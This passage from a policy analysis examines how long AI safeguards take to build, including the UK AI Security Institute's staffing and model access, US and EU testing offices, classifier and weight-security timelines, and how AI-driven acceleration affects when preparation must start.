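| First published pre-release test | November 2024 | 19 |
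| First report on trends across models | December 2025 | 32 |
| Over 100 technical staff | By March 2026 | 35 |
| Legal right to see models | Not by December 2026 | – |

The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wanted 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The institute had just over 30 in May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models.

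The first £100 million was start-up money with no fixed yearly amount. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million per financial year, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's total government backing at £360 million.

The institute began testing unreleased models less than eight months after Hogarth arrived, but it kept those early results private, so outsiders could not judge the quality of the tests. Its first published pre-release test, run with its American counterpart, covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out four weeks after the model did. For a government that wants work others can check, the 19 months from the first funding to that publication are a better guide.

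Some results take time no matter how many people an institute hires. The AI Security Institute's first trends report drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In that report, the institute could compare how long experts needed to break the safeguards on older and newer models only because it had tested both.

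The preparation proved useful in April 2026, when the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. A new team could not have done this in its first months, even with the same access.

### What money can buy quickly

The taskforce had funding from the start and soon got computing power for its researchers by working with the prime minister's data science team. Isambard-AI, a large public supercomputer in Bristol, took longer. The taskforce was helping to set it up in October 2023, and it went into service in July 2025. An institute can rent computing capacity in the meantime, but the capacity has to be secure because the tests involve unreleased models and answers about weapons.

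Famous researchers were harder to get. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that the taskforce might attract some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined about seven months later. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some described the job to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay long, so the institute has to keep recruiting to stay the same size.

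The institute also has to keep rebuilding its tests. In 2024 its safeguards team mostly asked models harmful questions and tried to get answers. For models that carry out tasks by themselves, Davies said, the team had to design whole environments, with imitation search tools and websites. By 2026 the institute was testing whether models could complete a 32-step attack that would take a skilled person 20 hours, on a simulated company network. Testers also have to get the best performance out of a model, since a clumsy test can make a dangerous model look safe. In 2024 the institute checked its skill by entering a public competition for AI agents, where it ranked among the top three teams.

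Some tests require classified information, because testers can't judge how much a model would help someone build a weapon without knowing what attackers lack. Vetting an outsider for the highest clearances can take months. The UK institute shortened the wait by hiring people from the intelligence agencies. One of them, Adam Beaumont, was the institute's interim director in early 2026 and had been the top AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser had joined the institute's advisory board by September 2023.

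### Access without a right to it

The institute got promises of access to models almost immediately. The leading companies had made them by September 2023, and nine companies agreed at Bletchley Park to work with governments on tests before and after release. Because the promises were voluntary, ministers didn't need to wait for a law but couldn't enforce them.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the policy was in place "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure US systems first.

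*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the White House soon reversed its decision. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days without access and conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted. The institute's three years of hiring and research were of little use for testing a model its staff couldn't access.

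Parliament could require companies to share models, but ministers have not proposed this. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A year later the institute still had none. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes plans to look at how organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses, perhaps through a cybersecurity bill that ministers introduced in November 2025. Such reporting would help officials learn what had gone wrong, but it would not let them demand a model before release.

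A British law might not be enough to secure testers' access to the most capable models, because these come from American companies, which could delay a British launch or obey their own government first. An agreement with the US government might protect access better, though a new administration could abandon it.

### The American and European offices

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in November 2023. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Three months later, it and the British institute published their test of Claude. The US institute reached this step in about a year, compared with 19 months for Britain. It could learn from the British work because the two governments had agreed in spring 2024 to make their testing compatible.

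In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though NIST's website has since started using the abbreviation CAISSI. The center's mission also changed. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, helping people deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries.

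CAISI has far less money than the British institute. It had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, while the British institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million, almost six times as much. The think tank estimated that even a limited version of CAISI would need $26 million. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, and the White House's science adviser has told Congress that it would benefit from more funding, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that the centre was still looking for AI experts in March.

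Its workload grew anyway. In 2026 NIST listed assessments of three openly available Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, along with joint work with the British institute and advice on preparing for incidents. Testing the Chinese models takes staff time but, unlike testing Fable 5, requires no access agreement, because anyone can download them.

Unlike the British institute, the European Union's AI Office can fine developers, but it had to recruit specialists while lawyers and officials were setting up the rules. In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff in five units, only one of which dealt with AI safety. By 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, similar to the British institute. Many of them write guidance, promote European AI or enforce the law, so the total is a poor measure of how many can test a model.

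### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they decide how strictly to do it. They start from five assumptions:

- AI that transforms society could plausibly arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks.
- Nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
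- Competent institutions take a long time to build.

The argument depends heavily on the last assumption. If a government could build a good agency in a month, it could wait until the dangers were clear.

Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise and collect information about AI. Companies would report on their most advanced models, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and allied governments would share what they learned. Agencies would develop both voluntary and compulsory testing, and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights. Winter and Bullock oppose leaving AI safety to the market because competition pushes companies to hurry and the public suffers much of the harm from a disaster. They also oppose strict rules for now, because nobody knows enough to say what the rules should forbid, and developers might move to countries with weaker ones.

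Winter and Bullock also want legal definitions that officials can update quickly. California's SB 53 writes its computing threshold into the statute. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law won't cover those models until someone changes the threshold. Winter and Bullock expect these proposals to cost taxpayers some money but to burden companies very little.

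The British record mostly supports them on timing. If Britain had waited to set up its institute until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and had then moved at its 2023 pace, the institute would have begun testing unreleased models around January 2027 and published its first such test around November 2027. Open models trail the leading ones by only a few months, so people might be able to download a model like Mythos before the new institute could test one.

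A government can open an office and start some tests within nine months. A country starting now might be faster, because it can use Inspect, the testing software that Britain has given away since 2024. Australia consulted the British institute's Jade Leung in 2025 and opened its own centre in 2026. But Britain had advantages that other countries may lack. Hogarth could go straight to the prime minister, had £100 million to spend, and began before many other governments were competing for the same researchers.

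Britain has followed only part of the advice. It built expertise but gave the institute no power to demand information. The US government had the reverse problem in June 2026, when it used an existing legal power without an agreed way to judge the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that intelligence agencies and the military, which tend to prefer secrecy and central control, may take over if civilian agencies lack testers. They want CAISI to start developing tests now for open models, whose safeguards users can remove, because nobody can improvise such tests in a crisis.

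### Idle, captured or looking the wrong way

If the dangers arrive late or never, governments will have paid for testers they didn't need. The expense is a fairly small objection at £66 million a year, and the staff can do research between tests. A bigger drawback may be that experts who join the government can no longer work on safety inside AI companies.

A government may also have good testers and ignore them, which is more worrying. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before officials took it offline, yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as peripheral to the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president. Hiring more testers would not have solved this, but a rule requiring officials to obtain and consider a technical assessment before restricting a model might have helped.

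An institute can also become too close to the companies it tests. Many of the British institute's staff came from those companies, and Hogarth invested early in Anthropic but sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The companies decide what to share. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers get no information about how companies train their models, although the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". The institute also keeps much of its research private. It has good reasons not to publish instructions for an attack, but secrecy makes it harder to notice if testers have gone easy on a company.

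The institute depends on companies for access to their models, which could make it cautious about publishing results that would embarrass them. There is little sign of this so far, as it has criticized every leading company's safeguards in its published results. A legal right to test models would reduce the pressure to be cautious.

Governments can put pressure on testers too. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Assessments of Chinese models continued to appear, but the public needs to know about American models too. Computer Weekly reported in July that Britain's institute would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move may help it get attention in a crisis, but it also puts it closer to politicians who want AI investment. In September the Business and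 Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting.

The hardest objection to answer is that an institute may prepare for the wrong danger. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and ministers emphasised national security and crime in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute still studies how AI influences people and whether humans can keep control of AI, but people most worried about discrimination or lost jobs will think the institute is testing for the wrong things. CAISI's focus has moved further, towards competition with China.

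People who know how to run a fair test, write software for it and negotiate with a company can apply those skills to a new danger, as the institute did when it moved from chatbots to agents. Subject experts are less interchangeable, since a virologist can't easily take over a hacking test. This is a reason to keep a few experts in each dangerous subject, even when little is happening in it, and to add more when the evidence changes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the institute should not overstretch its technical staff by also funding research or managing AI across the public sector.

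Flexible powers, unlike testing staff, carry the risk that officials will use them without published criteria. The export law behind the Fable 5 order allowed this, though it was in place years ahead, much as Winter and Bullock would advise. A legislature can limit the risk by requiring published reasons, a quick appeal and an expiry date when it grants the power. Lawmakers will need time to negotiate those limits, which is one more reason to begin before an emergency.

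## What sets the preparation times and which work must start first

Anthropic can often repair a classifier within days, while the EU needed more than five years before it could fine an AI developer. Part of that gap exists because the repair revises an existing safeguard and the EU was building a new one, so the table separates revisions from first builds.

| Safeguard | First build | Revision or activation | Slowest step | Evidence | Can one company act alone? |
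|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security at SL5 | About 2–5 years | 6 months to activate (goal) | Buildings and chips | Estimates and plans | No |
| Biology classifiers | 20 months | Often 1–10 days per repair | Probably research and reducing false alarms | Completed, by the company's account | Yes |
| Cyber classifiers | Built on the biology ones | At least 9 weeks to adapt, up to 19 days to repair | Reducing false alarms, talks with the government | Completed, few engineering dates | Mostly |
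| Software repair | – | About 2 weeks to fix, then 6–15 weeks to install | Maintainers' checks, then installation | Completed, patchy counts | Only for its own code |
| US DNA screening policy | 17 years from the first guidance | 29 months from order to full effect | Political decisions and drafting | Completed steps and a fixed schedule | No |
| Covid vaccines | 11 months, after years of research | 100 days (goal) | Trials | Completed | No |
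| EU AI Act | 63 months | 8 months to amend | Negotiation | Completed | No |
| First EU harmonised standard | 41 months | – | Drafting | Completed | No |
| US rules for frontier models | 23 months (California) | 3 days (federal order under a 2018 law) | Political agreement | Completed | No |
| British testing institute | 19 months to a published pre-release test | 6 days to report on Mythos Preview | Hiring | Completed | No |

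The SL5 figure matters most for planning but has the weakest evidence, because nobody has reached SL5 yet. Most of the other rows are based on a single completed case, so another country or company could easily take half or twice as long.

### What makes a safeguard slow

Getting people to agree takes a large share of the time. The need for consensus helps explain why the EU's first harmonised standard took much longer than its code of practice, and why the AI Act took far longer to pass than to amend. Anthropic could build its biology classifiers without anyone else's agreement. In June 2026 it did need someone else's agreement, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days, although the repair may have taken only days of engineering.

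Buildings and chips take a long time even when everybody agrees, and a short delay in starting can become a long delay in finishing. An AI company that asks for a security feature a month after tapeout, when the chip's design is final, has to wait for the next design. Legislatures can work similarly. Both of Scott Wiener's bills began in January or February and reached the governor by September, so a sponsor who misses the start of the year may lose the whole year. For safeguards like these, a planner should subtract the preparation time from the date the safeguard is needed, then move the start back to the last opening before the resulting date.

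Hiring is slow even for an employer with plenty of money, as the British institute found. Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards team in a month by moving people it already employed, which a government with one AI researcher cannot do.

Preparation time also depends on whether people can correct a safeguard after it goes into use. Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with a crude classifier because a false alarm only sent the user to a weaker model, and engineers could retrain the classifier later. A vaccine maker can't take back a harmful dose, so it has to run trials first. Shielded rooms fall in between, since testers can find a leak before the model weights are moved in, but fixing it may mean taking down a wall. Developers who can correct a safeguard later can do some of their testing after launch, which shortens the measured preparation time but moves some of the risk onto the public.

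These causes tend to occur together. For example, SL5 needs construction, chips, vetted staff and government cooperation, and there are too few cases to tell how many months each adds.

### Counting back from December 2028

If a planner expects a dangerous capability in December 2028, subtracting each preparation time from that date shows when the work must start. These start dates are illustrations, since the next project won't take exactly as long as the last one. The table also gives the start dates if the capability is expected a year earlier or a year later.

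| Safeguard | Preparation time | Latest start if needed December 2027 | Needed December 2028 | Needed December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security, longer estimate | 5 years | December 2022 | December 2023 | December 2024 |
| Weight security, shorter estimate | 3 years | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
| State law | 23 months | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
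| First classifier for a new subject | 20 months | April 2026 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| Adapted classifier | 9 weeks | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2029 |

As of early December 2026, both start dates for weight security in the middle scenario have passed, and a legislature would have to begin next month. If the capability arrives a year early, only the adapted classifier can still be ready on time. If it arrives a year late, a three-year security project could finish just in time if it starts immediately.

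A planner who has no idea which of the three years is right can still work out the average effect of a delay by giving each year a one-in-three chance. A law begun in January 2027 would be ready in December 2028, which is 12 months late in the first scenario and on time in the other two, or four months late on average. A law begun in January 2028 would be 24 months late, 12 months late or on time, or 12 months late on average. Waiting a year therefore adds an average of eight months without the law's protection.

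The same calculation gives seven months for a first classifier and one month for an adapted one. For weight security, it gives the full 12 months on either estimate, because a project begun in January 2027 would be late in all three scenarios, and each further month of waiting would add another month without the safeguard.

### The longest job does not always come first

Some safeguards are of little use until another one is ready, so a government shouldn't necessarily start with a general AI law, even though the AI Act took longer than any other completed safeguard.

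Laws often depend on standards and testers. The EU had already passed its duties for high-risk systems but postponed them, largely because the standards were late. If a similar law had to apply in December 2028, and the standard took 41 months and companies needed another 15 to adapt, someone would have had to request the standard by April 2024. California avoided this problem because SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks. A government that is short of time can do the same to get a law sooner, but the law will be weaker.

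Hiring testers can't wait for the law either. At Britain's pace, a country that wants to have published a pre-release test by December 2028 has to begin by May 2027, and one that wants 100 technical staff by then should have begun in January 2026. A country that starts on a law in January 2027 should therefore start hiring testers at the same time. Otherwise its officials may have the power to stop a model but no one who can tell them whether to use it, much like the US government in June 2026.

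Classifiers depend partly on the security of the weights, because a thief can run a stolen model without the classifiers. Cost would not stop the thief, since RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A state that steals a model may well keep it to itself, in which case the classifiers would still stop an ordinary customer from getting help with a weapon. They lose most of their value if the weights end up on the internet. According to RAND, one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently by 2024.

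Which work must start first also depends on whether the harm from a delay can be undone. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so security that arrives a month after the theft protects only the next model. Engineers could fix a biology classifier as quickly and easily as a cyber classifier, but being late with the biology classifier is worse, because a company can rebuild its computers after a hacking attack, whereas nobody can withdraw a virus that is already spreading. SB 53 could have come six months later without much harm, because most of the companies it covers already had frameworks, but a late law matters a lot if one developer refuses to take precautions.

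On these grounds, weight security should come first, because it takes years, other safeguards depend on it, and the harm from finishing late cannot be undone. Testing staff should come next. Setting up an institute takes less time than passing many laws, but legislators, regulators and officials with emergency powers all rely on these staff, and they cost little. DNA screening and mask stockpiles also belong near the top, since they take years and would help against a virus from any source. Work on a classifier for a subject that has none should start in early 2027. The nine-week adaptation can wait if the company keeps the design, the weaker backup model and the experienced engineers that made that speed possible.

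A planner who puts weight security first still has to decide what to do if it isn't ready in time. The company could hold the model back or keep the weights in one of the small, restricted centres that RAND thinks organisations can already build. Both options reduce sales, but they are available in 2028, when an SL5 data centre may not be finished.

### Preparing the slow parts in advance

Preparing early lets a company make the most disruptive decision later, though it doesn't shorten the whole job. Suppose SL5 takes five years, with 54 months for buildings, chips and vetting and six months for moving the weights and cutting off the network. For a capability due in December 2028, the first part has to start in December 2023. But the company doesn't have to decide whether to disconnect its researchers from the internet until June 2028, when it will know far more about its models. Without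 the preparation, it would have to make that decision four and a half years earlier or give up the safeguard.

CEPI's plan for vaccines within 100 days also depends on work done in advance, but on prototypes and factories rather than shielded rooms. The 2018 export law was also in place before it was needed for AI models, although Congress hadn't passed it with them in mind.

Money spent preparing for a threat that never comes can't be recovered. Preparations also cost money to maintain, because masks expire, chips become outdated, and SL5 companies have to screen their staff again every 13 to 18 months. How much of the spending is wasted depends on what else the preparations are useful for. Masks help in a natural pandemic, and repaired software keeps out ordinary criminals, but a room shielded well enough to stop a state from reading a computer's radio signals has few other uses.

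A simple test is whether

**chance that the threat comes × harm prevented > cost of preparing**

With invented numbers, spending $1 billion on shielded buildings that have a one-in-ten chance of being useful is worth it if they would then prevent more than $10 billion of harm. The inequality is hard to apply in practice because nobody has good figures for the first two quantities. The company also pays the cost while other people suffer most of the harm, so a board and a government can both use honest numbers and reach opposite answers.

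### How much of the work AI can do

AI has already made formal verification, a very slow kind of security work, much faster. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls everything else on a computer). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

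Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The team started with existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, but can try only some of the possible inputs. The team turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements that the program would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

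The two proofs differ in scope as well as speed. The seL4 researchers proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while Claude proved that particular test programs don't crash, on a model of one type of chip running one task at a time. EconoTimes points out that the libraries may still contain other bugs. The twenty person-years also measure labour rather than elapsed time, so a team of ten could do the work in two calendar years.

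The fuller kind of proof was still taking years in 2026. Proofcraft (2026), a company, has been extending the seL4 proofs to a common family of 64-bit Arm chips. In April 2024 it announced the proof that the kernel works correctly, in April 2025 the proof that programs can't tamper with one another's data, and in August 2026 the proof that they can't spy on one another. The project began before the latest models existed, so it is weak evidence of how long the same proofs would take if someone started today.

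Formal proof suits AI unusually well. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and makes the model try again. People still have to decide what to prove, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying the right properties and choosing sensible assumptions. They work for a firm that sells this expertise, but something similar happened with the repair of AI-found software flaws, where Claude sped up the search and the human checks became the slow step. Those checks are hard to skip, because 14 of 27 findings described in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* had a mismatched severity rating, and 13 of those ratings were too high.

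AI should therefore help most where a computer can check the result quickly. This is partly true of retraining classifiers, attacking them to find weaknesses, and writing simple software fixes. Installation may also be getting faster. Anthropic wrote in its first Glasswing update that patched software was reaching users much more quickly.

It is much less obvious how AI would speed up pouring concrete, manufacturing a chip, interviewing an employee's references or waiting for volunteers in a vaccine trial to be exposed to the virus. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but Parliament and the EU governments spent 32 months deciding what the AI Act should say. AI may also help testing institutes less than they hope. The evaluation group METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon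 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A short calculation shows why this matters. If the steps follow one another, then

**new time = old time × (1 − share of the work AI speeds up + that share ÷ speed-up)**

If AI does three-quarters of the work on a 20-month classifier project ten times as fast, the project takes 6.5 months. If AI speeds up a fifth of the work on a five-year security project by the same factor, that project still takes 49 months. The shares are guesses, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Even if AI did that fifth instantly, the security project would take four years. As AI improves, the difference between fast and slow safeguards will probably grow, giving planners even more reason to start the slow ones first.

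### AI may also bring the deadline closer

Attackers and AI developers get the same faster tools. METR measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow about tenfold each year.

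Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks in November 2026. Two more years at the same pace would bring them to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The horizon would grow by half during a nine-week adaptation and about 47-fold during 20 months of work on a company's first classifier. Engineers on the longer project would have to design for a model very different from any they could test at the start. Over five years the horizon would grow by a factor of about 100,000, which is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

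The trend looks fairly solid as a measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace an error of that size shifts a date by only about four months. The true doubling time could be different if more skilled people did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

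METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the tasks that developers can most easily train models to do. Newsroom America reported that models were weaker at work that takes judgement. The trend towards longer time horizons is therefore better evidence about the danger of hacking than about the danger of biological weapons, where an attacker also has to succeed in a laboratory.

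AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret what they saw.

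If a planner had arrived at December 2028 by assuming the older pace, a doubling of that pace would move the date to December 2027. The range of 1.3 to 3 times would put it between August 2027 and the middle of 2028. In the calculation above, AI took 11 months off a five-year security project, so a threat that arrives 12 months sooner would cancel out that gain. The classifier project would still gain, since it would finish more than 13 months sooner.

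### The case for waiting

People who would rather wait can point to work that began too early. The EU proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT existed and had to add rules for general-purpose models later. The experts writing the Act's standards also started while its text was still changing. A company that orders shielded buildings now could get the wrong ones, because the SL5 specification isn't final. Thiergart and colleagues also want companies to invest in detecting malicious training data, though they admit the necessary breakthroughs may never come.

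Waiting for better AI tools saves money on software but hardly ever saves time. A team that starts today can switch to the better tools when they arrive, so it should finish no later than a team that waited. Rapid progress in AI is another argument for waiting only if the team that starts today keeps using today's tools. In that case, if better tools will cut a 20-month classifier project to 6.5 months a year from now, a company that waits for them will finish in 18.5 months. Even then, the same wait would make a five-year security project finish about a month later than starting now.

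Rules that come too early can do more damage than an unneeded building, because everyone has to follow them. A legislature that bans the wrong thing may slow useful research without reducing the real danger, and undoing the ban takes another round of negotiation.

Advocates of an early start can accept most of this, because much of what they want is reversible. Winter and Bullock's radical optionality depends on the difference between preparing to restrict AI and restricting it. A government can hire testers, collect information, and draft a bill without forbidding anything. An AI company can tell its chip maker what it will need, choose sites with room for a guarded perimeter, and start vetting staff. If the danger doesn't appear, the testers can take other jobs and the government can shelve the bill. A release ban or a disconnected network is a burden from the first day, so it is reasonable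 to ask for much better evidence before imposing one.

The distinction isn't exact. Money spent on a building can't be recovered, and officials may misuse a power created in advance unless legislators limit it from the start.

Before ordering a large building, a company can reduce the risk of waste by testing the design on a small scale. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it ran workloads in isolated prototypes to measure how much isolation slowed its researchers. A trial like that takes months and costs far less than a data centre. If the slowdown is tolerable, the company can order the building with more confidence. If it isn't, the company still has time to find and use another design. Talks with the chip maker shouldn't wait for the results, because asking for a feature takes little effort and missing the tapeout could cause years of delay.
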